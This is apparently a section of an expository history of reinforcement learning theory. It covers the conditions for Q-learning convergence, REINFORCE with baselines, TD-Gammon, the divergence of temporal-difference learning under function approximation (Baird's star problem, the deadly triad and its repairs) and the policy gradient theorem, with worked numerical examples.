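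The game also shows how Q-learning relates to methods that build a model. If the agent replays its old experience many times, it ends up with the optimal values for a model estimated from that experience. This is the control counterpart of Sutton's theorem about TD(0) on repeated data.

### Every action in every state, infinitely often

Watkins and Dayan assumed bounded rewards and a step size α with 0 ≤ α < 1. The step sizes used for each state-action pair must also meet the standard conditions from the first section, including that they sum to infinity. Finitely many steps below 1 have a finite sum, so the agent must try every action in every state infinitely often.

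Watkins and Dayan's convergence theorem for Q-learning requires that every action be tried infinitely often in every state, which they called its most important condition. They acknowledged that this may seem strong but argued that no method could guarantee an optimal policy with less, since any finite number of trials of a random outcome can mislead. The trials can come in any order and need not form one continuous run.

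The two-state task shows what happens without exploration. Suppose all entries start at zero, the agent always takes the action with the highest entry, and it breaks the first tie by stopping. The entry for stopping becomes positive while the entry for continuing stays at zero, so the agent stops in every later episode and collects 2, although continuing is worth 9.41. More episodes will not help, because the agent never tries continuing.

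A simple remedy is ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent takes a random action with probability ε and the highest-valued action otherwise. If the agent can keep returning to every state, a constant ε satisfies the condition for Q-learning. The table then converges to Q∗, although the agent never stops taking random actions.

Sarsa needs stronger conditions than Q-learning to converge to Q∗, because its values depend on the actions the agent takes. Singh and colleagues proved that it converges if the agent never stops exploring but explores at a rate that falls to zero, a condition they called "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration". One schedule that works is ε = c/n(s), where n(s) counts the visits to state s and c is between 0 and 1. The terms 1/n shrink to zero but have an infinite sum, so the agent never stops trying each action. The proof treats Sarsa as Q-learning plus an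 error, the gap between the value of the action taken and the value of the best action. That gap disappears as the agent becomes greedy. If the rate stays above zero, as with a constant ε, Sarsa can still converge, but to a policy that is optimal only given the continuing exploration.

These results do not show how to explore efficiently. In his memoir, Watkins describes Q-learning on a 500 × 500 grid with ε = 0.1 and initial values below the true ones. Knowledge of the target spreads backwards slowly and unevenly, and the agent falls into suboptimal "path habits". Initial values that are too high make the agent try everything, which is fine on a small grid but wasteful on a larger one. He concludes that reinforcement learning supplies half an algorithm and that "the other half is the control of exploration".

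In *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, Zhang (2025) proved a later version of the Q-learning convergence theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. Zhang did this because published convergence proofs in the field have contained serious errors. For example, researchers had to correct a major result in their 2012 paper on actor-critic methods.

The verified theorem assumes that the agent collects data under a fixed policy. That policy must let the agent get from any state-action pair to any other, and its visits must not follow a regular cycle. The step size at time t is 1/(t + 2)^ν, with ν between ⅔ and 1. The standard conditions also allow ν down to ½, and Zhang attributes the narrower range to the method of proof. Unlike the 1992 theorem, it uses one step-size schedule for the whole table, as most practical programs do. The theorem does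 not cover policy gradient methods, which Zhang expects to be much harder to formalise because the distribution of the data changes whenever the policy does.

### REINFORCE and the log-derivative trick

Q-learning improves behaviour by estimating values. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, showed how to improve a policy's parameters without estimating values. Most of the paper concerns tasks where each action earns an immediate reward. The learner is a neural network with units that choose their outputs at random, but the argument applies to any policy π_θ whose probabilities change smoothly with θ.

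Take a task with a single state, and let r(a) be the expected reward for action a. The expected reward of the policy is:

J(θ) = Σ_a π_θ(a) r(a)

Only the probabilities depend on θ, so the gradient is:

∇J(θ) = Σ_a r(a) ∇π_θ(a)

The agent cannot compute this sum because it does not know r(a) for every action. It can only act and see what reward it gets. The log-derivative trick turns the sum into an average over the agent's own actions. By the chain rule, ∇ log π_θ(a) = ∇π_θ(a) / π_θ(a), and therefore:

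∇J(θ) = Σ_a π_θ(a) r(a) ∇ log π_θ(a) = E[ r ∇ log π_θ(a) ]

The agent chooses an action, observes the reward r, and computes r ∇ log π_θ(a), which is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of expected reward. The division by π_θ(a) in ∇ log π_θ(a) gives more weight to the results of unlikely actions, to compensate for how rarely the agent sees them. The derivation never differentiates the reward, so the reward can come from a formula, a game or a person pressing a button, and it can change abruptly from one action to the next.

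Williams's general rule changes each parameter θ_i by:

Δθ_i = α_i (r − b_i) ∂ log π_θ(a) / ∂θ_i

REINFORCE stands for "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor × Offset Reinforcement × Characteristic Eligibility", which is the form of this rule. The nonnegative factor is the learning rate α_i. The offset reinforcement is the reward minus a baseline b_i. The characteristic eligibility is the derivative of log π_θ(a), which measures how strongly the parameter influenced the choice of action.

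Theorem 1 in the paper concerns the average update. Its inner product with the gradient of expected reward is never negative, so on average θ does not move in a direction that lowers J, to first order. If every learning rate is positive, the inner product is zero only where the gradient itself is zero. If all the learning rates equal the same α, the average update is exactly α∇J(θ). The reason is that the average change in θ_i is α_i ∂J/∂θ_i, which makes the inner product a sum of squares with nonnegative weights:

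E[Δθ] · ∇J(θ) = Σ_i α_i (∂J/∂θ_i)² ≥ 0

### A two-action example

Suppose an agent takes the better of two actions with probability p = sigmoid(θ) = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) and the worse one with probability 1 − p. The better action gives a reward of 1 and the worse one gives 0. The expected reward is p, and its gradient with respect to θ is p(1 − p). At θ = 0, p is 0.5 and the true gradient is 0.25.

The derivative of log π_θ(a) is 1 − p = 0.5 for the better action and −p = −0.5 for the worse one. Without a baseline, a single trial gives an estimate of 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 or 0 × (−0.5) = 0. The mean is 0.25, which equals the true gradient, and the variance is 0.0625.

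Adding 10 to both rewards does not meaningfully change the task, and the true gradient is still 0.25. But the estimates become 11 × 0.5 = 5.5 and 10 × (−0.5) = −5, and the variance rises to about 27.6. Reducing the typical error of an averaged estimate to a tenth of the gradient takes 100 trials with the original rewards and 44,100 after the shift.

Subtracting the average reward as a baseline removes the problem:

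| Rewards | Baseline | Estimate after better action | Estimate after worse action | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | none | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| 11 and 10 | none | 5.5 | −5 | 0.25 | 27.56 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 11 and 10 | 10.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

Subtracting the baseline makes the worse action's below-average reward negative. The derivative is also negative, so their product is positive, and both actions lead to the same correct update.

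### Which baselines work

A baseline leaves the mean unchanged because the probabilities always add up to 1:

E[ b ∇ log π_θ(a) ] = b Σ_a ∇π_θ(a) = b ∇1 = 0

This requires that b not depend on the action just taken, though it may depend on the state or on earlier rewards. A common choice is a running average of past rewards, which the agent updates only after using the old average as the baseline.

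The variance falls to zero in the example only because there are two actions with fixed rewards and equal probabilities. At p = 0.9 with rewards of 1 and 0, using the average reward of 0.9 as the baseline gives a variance of 0.0576, while using no baseline gives 0.0009. A baseline of 0.1 brings the variance to zero, because the ideal baseline here weights each reward by the probability of the other action. If both rewards are 10 higher, however, the variance without a baseline is about 9.2, while the average-reward baseline still gives 0.0576. The average reward can therefore be worse than using no baseline, but it protects against a large constant in the rewards.

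Williams noted that his theorem holds equally for all baselines, so it gives no basis for choosing one. In experiments, using a running average of rewards as the baseline often sped up learning greatly. Dayan had tested the baseline that minimises variance and found only a slight further gain in speed.

A baseline can also affect which action the agent settles on. Williams gives the example of an older algorithm, equivalent to REINFORCE without a baseline, that adjusts p itself by α r (1 − p) after the better action and by −α r p after the worse one. If α and p are both 0.5 and the actions give rewards of 1 and 0.8, p rises by 0.025 on average. But because every reward is positive, each choice of the worse action makes that action more likely. A run of such choices takes p from 0.5 to 0.3, 0.18, 0.108 and so on. The probability that the agent never takes the better action is ½ × 0.7 × 0.82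 × 0.892 × …, or about 22 per cent. A smaller α reduces this probability but does not eliminate it. With a baseline of 0.9, p rises whichever action the agent takes.

### One reward for a whole episode

Williams extended the method to episodes of k steps with a single reward at the end. The update uses the sum of the derivatives from every step:

Δθ = α (r − b) Σ_t ∇ log π_θ(a_t | s_t)

The log-derivative trick also works with whole episodes in place of single actions. The probability of an episode is the product of the policy's probabilities for the actions and the environment's probabilities for the states. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out of the gradient because they do not depend on θ, so the agent needs no model of the environment. Williams proved that the conclusions of Theorem 1 hold for this version. The agent can keep a running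 sum for each parameter during the episode and multiply it by r − b when the reward arrives.

Every action in the episode receives the same credit, so after a win the update makes blunders more likely along with good moves. This averages out over many games, since blunders are more common in losses, but the averaging can take a very long time. If the agent in the two-action example makes 100 choices per episode with the same θ, and only the first affects the reward, the expected gradient estimate is still 0.25, but its variance rises from 0.0625 to about 12.4. A baseline of 0.5 only halves the variance, to about 6.2. Williams reported that REINFORCE was generally very slow even when it succeeded and that the episodic version was especially slow.

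An action can affect only the rewards that come after it, so if rewards arrive during the episode, the agent can leave out the earlier ones. Williams mentioned this improvement without working it out. The policy gradient theorem of 1999 made it possible to replace the observed rewards with learned action values.

### What each method needs and promises

| | Q-learning with a table | REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|
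| What it learns | the value of each action in each state | the parameters of a policy |
| Where the data may come from | any policy that keeps trying every action | the current policy |
| Source of exploration | a separate rule, such as ε-greedy | the policy's own randomness |
| Guarantee in 1992 | optimal action values, with probability one | the right direction, on average, for each update |

Unlike the Q-learning guarantee, which covers the final result, REINFORCE's covers only a single step. The gradient gives the uphill direction from the current parameters but no information about higher peaks elsewhere. Individual updates can also go the wrong way, as half of them do in the shifted example. Williams conjectured that REINFORCE would usually end up at a local maximum, with a small probability of getting stuck somewhere worse. He listed the lack of a general convergence theory among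 the method's main disadvantages. Global convergence was proved for some policy gradient methods only decades later.

REINFORCE has no separate requirement that the agent keep trying every action. As the policy becomes more certain, it produces less data about the alternatives. Williams studied this with a unit that draws a number from a normal distribution and learns both the mean and the standard deviation. The standard deviation, which sets how widely the unit searches, shrinks when a draw close to the mean turns out better than usual and grows when a distant draw does. But if rewards are never negative and there is no baseline, the standard deviation can shrink to zero before the mean reaches a local maximum of expected reward. Researchers have since cited the role of exploration in Q-learning and REINFORCE when arguing about what trained agents can learn.

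However, REINFORCE applies to problems that a Q-learning table cannot handle. A policy that uses the normal distribution above can choose among infinitely many actions, whereas Q-learning has to find the maximum over all of them at every update. The episodic derivation does not require the Markov property, because the environment's probabilities drop out even if they depend on the whole past. REINFORCE also works with any policy that has suitable derivatives, including a neural network, although it may find only a local optimum. Q-learning's guarantee depends on storing the values in a table, and Watkins had already shown in his thesis that the method may fail to converge correctly when they are stored in another form.

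## Temporal-difference learning with approximated values, 1995 to 2016

The convergence proofs of 1988 to 1993 cover values stored in a table or computed by a linear formula with at least as many weights as states. Backgammon has far too many positions for either, so a program that learns their values must use far fewer weights than states. In the early 1990s, one such program played nearly as well as the world's best players. At about the same time, researchers found tiny tasks on which similar methods produced errors that grew without limit.

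### TD-Gammon

*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) described a backgammon program built on a neural network, a formula that passes its inputs through layers of simple nonlinear units with adjustable weights. The network estimated each side's chances of winning from a given board position. It learned by a form of TD(λ) that replaces the linear version's feature vector with the gradient of the network's output with respect to its weights. For a linear formula, the two are identical.

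The program trained by playing against itself. After each dice roll, the network scored every legal move, and the program played the one with the best score for the side to move. The network's weights started out random, so its early play was random too, and those games could last thousands of moves instead of the usual 50 to 60. After 200,000 games, a network with 40 hidden units, given only the positions of the pieces, still learned to play about as well as Neurogammon. Neurogammon was Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from expert games and won the 1989 Computer Olympiad.

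Later versions also used Neurogammon's hand-designed features, and from version 2.0 they searched two moves deep. The match results below come from Tesauro, and the training totals come from the encyclopedia article *TD Gammon*.

| Version | Training games | Games against top players | Net points | Points per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 300,000 | 51 | −13 | −0.25 |
| 2.0 | 800,000 | 38 | −7 | −0.18 |
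| 2.1 | 1,500,000 | 40 | −1 | −0.03 |

Forty games is a small sample for a dice game, so the experts' analysis of individual moves is better evidence. Bill Robertie, the former world champion who played version 2.1, judged the program to be within a few hundredths of a point per game of the best humans. Top players also changed their opening moves after seeing its analysis.

The network's estimates were often wrong by a tenth of a point or more, which should be too inaccurate for choosing between good moves. Tesauro thought the network could still rank the candidate positions correctly because those on any one turn are very similar, so it misjudges them all by about the same amount. He also thought the dice helped by forcing the program to see a wide variety of positions. But he had warned in an earlier paper, *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, that the algorithm might not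 converge even to a local optimum when the network is nonlinear.

### The simplest divergence

Divergence needs only two states and one weight. Let state A have the feature 1 and state B the feature 2, so that their estimated values are w and 2w. A always leads to B with reward zero. Suppose that the learner updates w only on this transition. The TD error is:

δ = 0 + γ × 2w − w = (2γ − 1) w

With γ = 0.9 and a step size of 0.1, each TD(0) update adds 0.1 × 0.8w to w, which multiplies it by 1.08. If w starts at 10, A's value is 10 and its target is 18. The update raises w to 10.8, but it also raises B's value from 20 to 21.6, so the target rises to 19.44 and the error grows from 8 to 8.64. After 100 updates, w is about 2,200 times its original size. A smaller step size slows the growth but doesn't stop it, and w diverges whenever γ is above ½.

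If no reward follows, the true values are both zero, and w = 0 represents them exactly. The learner fails to reach w = 0 because it never updates from B. If it did, and the episode ended after B with no reward, the TD error at B would be −2w. Since B's feature is 2, the update would subtract 0.4w. One pass through both states would multiply w by 1.08 × 0.6 = 0.648, so repeated passes would shrink w to zero.

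An on-policy learner must correct its value for B against what happens next, but an off-policy learner can skip this update. If the behaviour policy takes an action at B that the target policy would never take, the importance-sampling ratio is zero and the learner makes no correction.

### Baird's star problem

In 1995 Leemon Baird published a complete task with this flaw, known as the star problem. The standard version has seven states and two actions. One action leads to the seventh state, and the other to one of the remaining six at random. The target policy always chooses the first action. The behaviour policy chooses it one time in seven, so it visits all seven states equally often. Every reward is zero and γ is 0.99.

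The values depend on eight weights. Each of the first six states has its own weight w_i and the value 2w_i + w₈, and the seventh has the value w₇ + 2w₈. If w₇ starts at 10 and the other weights at 1, the first six states have the value 3 and the seventh has the value 12. Under the target policy, the next state is always the seventh, so the target for every state is 0.99 × 12 = 11.88.

One sweep applies the average update to all seven states, with a step size of 0.01. The values of the first six states are each 8.88 below the target, so their corrections all raise the shared weight w₈. The seventh state's value is only 0.12 above its target, so its own correction has little effect. But w₈ counts twice in the seventh state's value, which rises by 0.151, while the other six values rise by only 0.127 each. Their shortfall grows from 8.88 to 8.90, and with further sweeps the weights go to infinity.

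The method diverges on the star problem even though most conditions are favourable. The sweep uses exact averages, so noise does not cause the divergence. The weights can represent the true values, and the states' feature vectors are linearly independent, as Sutton's 1988 theorem requires. But the theorem also assumes that the learner updates along sequences generated by the process it is predicting, and this assumption does not hold in the star problem. The method converges if the learner visits states as often as the target policy would.

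### The theorem of Tsitsiklis and Van Roy

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997), in *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, proved that TD(λ) with linear approximation converges with probability one. Theirs was the first such proof to cover cases with fewer weights than states. They assumed that no feature is a weighted sum of the others, which is much weaker than Sutton's condition on the states' feature vectors.

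Fix a policy and let the process run forever, in such a way that it can get from any state to any other. Let d(s) be the share of time that it spends in state s in the long run. The proof measures the size of a value function by weighting each state by this share:

‖V‖² = Σ_s d(s) V(s)²

Now let (PV)(s) be the average of V over the states that can follow s. The square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, so:

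‖PV‖² ≤ Σ_s d(s) Σ_{s′} p(s′ | s) V(s′)² = Σ_{s′} d(s′) V(s′)² = ‖V‖²

The middle equality holds because d is the long-run distribution of states, so if the current state has distribution d, the next one does too. This step can fail with any other weighting, so the proof relies on on-policy data.

The right-hand side of the Bellman equation is TV = r + γPV, where r lists the expected rewards. The rewards cancel when two value functions are compared, which leaves:

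‖TV − TV′‖ ≤ γ ‖V − V′‖

So T is a contraction in this norm. The Q-learning proof also used a contraction, but with error measured as the largest error in any single entry. That measure doesn't work here because the next step can make the largest error bigger.

In general no choice of weights can represent TV exactly. The projection Π replaces it with the nearest value function that the features can represent, where distance is again weighted by d. The change is at right angles to the set of representable functions, so by Pythagoras' theorem a projection never makes a function larger. Applying T and then Π therefore still shrinks distances by at least the factor γ, and there is exactly one representable function that the combination leaves unchanged:

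V_{w∗} = ΠT V_{w∗}

It remains to connect this fixed point to the algorithm. The average TD(0) update at weights w is:

α Σ_s d(s) [ (TV_w)(s) − V_w(s) ] x(s)

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy showed that the inner product of the average update with w∗ − w is at least α(1 − γ)‖V_w − V_{w∗}‖². The average update therefore has a component towards w∗, whatever the current weights. Under the standard step-size conditions, a general theorem on stochastic approximation then implies that a single run converges to w∗ with probability one. The same argument works for every λ from 0 to 1, with a multi-step version of T.

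### How good the limit is

The limit V_{w∗} is usually not the best approximation that the features allow, which would be ΠV^π, the projection of the true values. Let E be the error of the limit and B the error of ΠV^π. The combination ΠT takes V_{w∗} to itself and V^π to ΠV^π, so the distance between V_{w∗} and ΠV^π is at most γE. Adding the two distances gives E ≤ γE + B, or E ≤ B/(1 − γ). For general λ the bound is:

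‖V_{w∗} − V^π‖ ≤ (1 − λγ)/(1 − γ) × ‖ΠV^π − V^π‖

At γ = 0.9, TD(0) could thus end up with ten times the smallest possible error. If the best weights give an error of 0.2, the limit could have an error of 2. The bound is pessimistic, however. The distances that make it up are at right angles, so Pythagoras' theorem can replace the simple addition. This reduces the factor to (1 − λγ)/√((1 − γ)(1 + γ − 2λγ)), an improvement for which Tsitsiklis and Van Roy credit V. Papavassiliou. At γ = 0.9 the factors are:

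| λ | Original factor | Tighter factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2.29 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 1.74 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 1.14 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the features can represent the true values exactly, B is zero and TD(λ) converges to those values for any λ. Otherwise, a larger λ gives a better guarantee about the limit, but experiments since Sutton's random walk suggest that a smaller λ often learns faster. The theorem gives no convergence rate, so it doesn't settle how to balance the guarantee against learning speed. Proofs of finite-time rates for TD came much later.

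The theorem also assumes a fixed policy. TD-Gammon learned from its own play, as the theorem requires, but its policy changed with every update and its network was nonlinear, so the theorem doesn't explain its success.

### Why TD is not gradient descent

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy explain that TD does not generally follow the gradient of a fixed measure of error, which rules out a simpler proof based on the fact that small enough steps downhill always reduce such an error. The average TD(0) update is a step downhill on the squared difference between V_w and its targets TV_w, with the targets held fixed. But the targets also depend on w, so they change after each step, and the next step goes downhill on a different error. The targets are fixed only at λ = 1, where they are the true values.

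No fixed error function has TD(0) as its gradient. One example that shows this is a table of values for three states visited in the repeating order 1, 2, 3. The average correction to V(1) depends on V(2), because state 2 comes next, but the correction to V(2) depends on V(3) and not on V(1). If both corrections came from the gradient of one function, the effect of V(2) on the correction to V(1) would have to equal the effect of V(1) on the correction to V(2), because mixed second derivatives don't depend on the order of differentiation. Here the first effect is proportional to γ and the second is zero.

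TD has no error measure that always decreases, so its stability depends on the contraction, which in turn depends on the distribution the data are sampled from. TD(1) is safer because it still follows a gradient and converges when that distribution is wrong, although the resulting weights fit the wrong states best.

### Two counterexamples

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy gave one counterexample for each of the theorem's main conditions. For the sampling condition, they considered a learner that picks states from some fixed distribution and then samples a next state for each. In the shorter 1996 version of their paper, *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, they state that for any distribution other than the process's own, some choice of features makes TD(0) diverge. (This needs γ to be close enough to 1.)

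Their construction uses zero rewards, a single weight and a next state that doesn't depend on the current one. For example, states A and B could have values w and 2w, with the next state being A one time in ten and B nine times in ten. The average next value is 1.9w, or 1.71w after discounting at 0.9, so the average TD error is 0.71w at A and −0.29w at B. Each correction to the weight is proportional to the error times the state's feature, which is 1 at A and 2 at B, giving 0.71w and −0.58w. If the learner samples both states equally often, the average is +0.065w, and w grows. If it samples them as often as the process visits them, the average is 0.1 × 0.71w − 0.9 × 0.58w = −0.451w, and w shrinks. Solving for the best-fitting w at every round would not help the learner that samples equally, because each round would multiply w by 1.026.

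The counterexample for nonlinear approximation uses the right sampling distribution. There are three states, and one weight determines all three of their values. Every reward is zero, so the true values are at the origin. As the weight increases, the point whose coordinates are the three estimated values spirals outwards from near the origin. Applying T to a point on the spiral moves it slightly towards the origin but also rotates it. The rotation brings it close to an outer arm, so the nearest point on the spiral is further from the origin than the original point. With repeated updates, the weight and the values both go to infinity.

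The spiral is smooth, but nobody would choose it to represent values. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy called the example contrived and presented it as a warning, leaving open whether ordinary neural networks could diverge in the same way.

### The deadly triad

Sutton and Barto call the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy training the "deadly triad". With linear approximation, removing any one of the three makes stable learning possible. Tabular Q-learning converges while bootstrapping from off-policy data, and linear TD(λ) converges on-policy while bootstrapping with approximation. Monte Carlo methods, which don't bootstrap, can combine approximation with off-policy data, though importance sampling may give them enormous variance. This rule doesn't extend to nonlinear approximation, because TD learning diverges on-policy in the spiral example.

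Learning diverges on the star problem even with a fixed target policy, so the changing policy of a control method isn't the cause. It also diverges with exact averages, so a perfect model of the environment wouldn't prevent it.

Each part of the triad is hard to give up. Large tasks need function approximation, and learning is often slower without bootstrapping. On-policy methods such as Sarsa are often good enough, but only off-policy methods can learn about many policies from one stream of experience.

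The triad doesn't always cause divergence. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, van Hasselt, Doron and Strub (2018) studied the question in deep Q-networks, which use a neural network to estimate action values. They pointed out that several successful algorithms combine all three parts of the triad, and concluded from this that the theory has at least a partial gap. The counterexamples prove that there is no general guarantee of convergence, but they don't show how often divergence happens in practice.

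### Three repairs and their costs

Baird proposed the residual gradient method together with the star problem. It does follow the gradient of a fixed error, because it takes into account that an update also changes the target:

Δw = α δ [ x(s) − γ x(s′) ]

In the example with values w and 2w, the bracket is 1 − 1.8 = −0.8 and the TD error is 0.8w. At a step size of 0.1, each update multiplies w by 0.936, so w shrinks toward zero even though the learner never updates from B.

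The method is stable, but it can learn the wrong values when outcomes are random. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a start state leads to H, which gives a reward of 1, or to T, which gives 0, with γ = 1. The true values of the start state, H and T are ½, 1 and 0, but minimising the average squared TD error gives ½, ¾ and ¼. The method lowers the value of H and raises that of T to reduce the jump from the start state, even though the coin alone causes that jump. To remove this bias, the learner needs two independent samples of the next state for each update, one for δ and one for the bracket. A simulator can supply both, but an agent in the real world gets only one. The method also often learns slowly.

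Gradient TD methods, which Sutton and colleagues introduced in 2008 and 2009, need only one sample. They minimise the distance between V_w and ΠTV_w, which is zero at the fixed point that ordinary TD looks for. The gradient of this error contains a product of two averages. The method estimates one of them with a second weight vector u and uses the latest transition for the other. In one version the updates are:

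Δu = β [ δ − u·x(s) ] x(s)

Δw = α [ u·x(s) ] [ x(s) − γ x(s′) ]

With off-policy data, the importance-sampling ratio multiplies both updates. The method needs twice the memory and a second step size β, and it usually learns more slowly than ordinary TD on tasks where ordinary TD works. Even when it converges, the fixed point may be far from the true values, because the error bound above relied on the contraction, which off-policy data can destroy.

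Emphatic TD, published in its full form in 2016, keeps a single weight vector and instead changes how much each update counts. It multiplies the TD(0) update by an emphasis F as well as by the importance-sampling ratio ρ:

F_t = 1 + γ ρ_{t−1} F_{t−1}

A state gets more emphasis if the target policy would have reached it from the states before it. This restores enough of the on-policy weighting to make the average update stable, but it adds variance. In the star problem, ρ is 7 when the behaviour policy chooses the target policy's action and 0 otherwise. The average of F approaches 100, but k such choices in a row multiply F by more than 6.9ᵏ. The average of F² grows without limit, by a factor of about 0.99² × 7 = 6.86 at every step. The average update converges on this problem, but a single run can be too erratic to use.

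### Q-learning with linear features

Linear Q-learning represents each action value as a weighted sum of features x(s, a) and applies the usual Q-learning error to the weights:

Δw = α [ r + γ max_b w·x(s′, b) − w·x(s, a) ] x(s, a)

This combines all three parts of the triad, and it diverges on some versions of the star problem. It is also harder to analyse than TD prediction, because the target policy changes whenever a different action becomes the highest-valued.

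*An Analysis of Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Melo, Meyn and Ribeiro, 2008) gave a sufficient condition for convergence when the behaviour policy is fixed. For every weight vector w and every direction in feature space, the average squared component of the features of the actions the agent takes must exceed 2γ² times that of the greedy actions by some fixed margin. At γ = 0.9, this factor is 1.62. If all actions have feature vectors of the same length, the condition can hold only when γ is below 1/√2, or about 0.71.

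These figures come from a corrected version of the paper, posted in November 2026, in which Melo and colleagues changed the condition and its proof. They say the condition will seldom hold in practice. They also proved that Sarsa with linear features converges if the agent keeps exploring and its policy changes smoothly enough as the weights change. The result doesn't cover exploration that fades to zero, because the policy then approaches a greedy one, which can switch abruptly between actions.

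More recent work shows that unmodified linear Q-learning need not diverge if the behaviour policy stays close to the greedy one. Meyn proved in 2024 that the weights eventually stay within a fixed bound. *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L^2* (Liu, Xie and Zhang, 2025) added a rate at which the average squared size of the weights falls to a bounded level. In both results, the agent takes a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise favours actions with higher estimated values. Once the weight vector is large, the strength of this preference depends on the vector's direction but not its length.

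This guarantee doesn't contradict the star problem, whose behaviour policy is fixed and far from its target policy. But it is weak, because the weights may keep moving inside the bounded set forever and the resulting policy may not be good. For Q-learning with a table, Liu and colleagues proved convergence to the optimal values under a similar behaviour policy.

Stronger guarantees require changes to the algorithm or restrictions on the features. One common change is a target network, a slowly updated copy of the weights that the algorithm uses to compute the targets. Wang (2026) reviews this work in *Q-Learning with Stable Infinite-Dimensional Linear Function Approximation* and reports that combining a target network with limits on the estimates gives finite-sample guarantees from a single run of experience.

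Wang's own method restricts the approximation so that it never increases the greatest difference between two value functions. The contraction from the table case therefore still holds, and the estimates converge to a unique fixed point. Their error after n steps is roughly proportional to 1/√n. How close the fixed point is to the optimal values depends on how well the features can represent them. The restriction also excludes many ordinary features, including the pair w and 2w, because any change in w would change B's value by twice as much.

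## The policy gradient theorem and actor-critic methods, 1999 to 2002

By 1997 researchers had proved that linear TD converges for prediction, but nobody had a comparable guarantee for control with approximated values. Several researchers therefore returned to adjusting the policy directly, as REINFORCE does. REINFORCE was slow because it used noisy returns to evaluate actions, so they looked for a way to use learned values while keeping the gradient correct.

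### The trouble with greedy choices

Suppose an agent estimates the values of two actions as 1.01 and 1.00 and uses ε-greedy exploration with ε = 0.1. It takes the first action with probability 0.95. If an update lowers the first estimate by 0.02, that probability drops to 0.05. If the probability were instead a sigmoid of the difference between the estimates, the same update would lower it from 0.5025 to 0.4975.

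The jump matters because a new policy visits different states. With fewer weights than states, the value estimates then shift to fit those states, which can switch the policy back. Baird and Moore, in *Gradient Descent for General Reinforcement Learning* (1998), pointed out that value-based methods can oscillate between the best and worst possible policies, even with unlimited training and shrinking step sizes. Gordon, in *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region* (2000), proved that the weights in one version of Sarsa stay bounded, though they may oscillate forever.

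Minimising value error can also lead to a bad policy even after the weights have converged. Baxter and Bartlett's *Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation* (2001) gives an example with two states, where state 1 gives a reward of 0 and state 2 a reward of 1. From either state, one action leads to state 2 with probability ⅔ and the other with probability ⅓. The learner has a single weight w, and values state 1 at 2w and state 2 at w. At γ = 0.9, the true values under the best policy are 6 and 7. TD(1) finds the weight with the smallest squared error, 4.33, which gives values of 8.67 and 4.33. An agent that acts greedily on these values chooses the action more likely to lead to state 1, and receives an average reward of ⅓ per step instead of ⅔. The feature is deliberately awkward, but any negative w would have ranked the states correctly and given the best policy.

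Greedy methods are also designed to find a deterministic policy, which may not be the best one if the agent cannot tell some states apart. Suppose the goal lies between two rooms that look identical, and the agent starts in either. An agent that always goes left never reaches the goal from the left-hand room, while one that goes left or right with equal probability at each step reaches it in two steps on average from either room.

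### The policy gradient theorem

In *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (1999), Sutton, McAllester and colleagues gave the policy its own parameters θ and asked how the expected return J(θ) changes with them. Changing θ affects both which actions the agent takes in each state and how often it reaches each state. The first effect is easy to calculate because the policy is known, but the second depends on the environment's transition probabilities, which are unknown.

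Let d(s) be the expected number of visits to state s in an episode, with a visit at time t counting as γᵗ. The policy gradient theorem is:

∇J(θ) = Σ_s d(s) Σ_a ∇π_θ(a|s) Q^π(s, a)

The formula contains d(s) but not its derivative. The agent can therefore estimate the gradient by following its current policy, since this produces states in the right proportions. It doesn't need to know how those proportions would change if the policy changed.

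The proof starts from V^π(s) = Σ_a π_θ(a|s) Q^π(s, a). The product rule gives:

∇V^π(s) = Σ_a ∇π_θ(a|s) Q^π(s, a) + Σ_a π_θ(a|s) ∇Q^π(s, a)

Call the first sum g(s). In the second sum, Q^π(s, a) is the expected reward plus γ times the average value of the next state. Neither the reward nor the transition probabilities depend on θ, so only the next state's value contributes to ∇Q^π:

∇V^π(s) = g(s) + γ Σ_a π_θ(a|s) Σ_{s′} p(s′|s, a) ∇V^π(s′)

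This is the Bellman equation with g(s) in place of the reward, so its solution is the expected discounted sum of g over the states the agent visits. From the start state, that sum is Σ_s d(s) g(s), which is the expression in the theorem.

The derivation does not ignore the effect of θ on later states. That effect is already in Q^π, which measures everything that follows an action. The two-state task from the first section illustrates this. In s₁ the agent can stop for a reward of 2 or continue to s₂ for nothing, and γ = 0.8. Let the probability of continuing be p = sigmoid(θ). At p = ½ the action values are 2 and 8, and the discounted number of visits to s₁ is 1/0.84, or 1.19. State s₂ offers no choice and contributes nothing, so the theorem gives:

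∇J = 1.19 × p(1 − p) × (8 − 2) = 1.79

Solving the Bellman equations for general p and differentiating the result gives the same number. If the agent used immediate rewards instead of action values and treated the visits as fixed, it would get 1.19 × 0.25 × (0 − 2) = −0.60. It would then learn to stop, because continuing brings reward only through the later visit to s₂.

To turn the theorem into an estimate from experience, the log-derivative trick gives:

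∇J(θ) = E[ Σ_t γᵗ Q^π(s_t, a_t) ∇ log π_θ(a_t|s_t) ]

Replacing Q^π with the observed return from time t gives a version of REINFORCE that leaves out rewards received before the action. Subtracting V^π(s_t) as a baseline replaces Q^π with the advantage and leaves the average gradient estimate unchanged.

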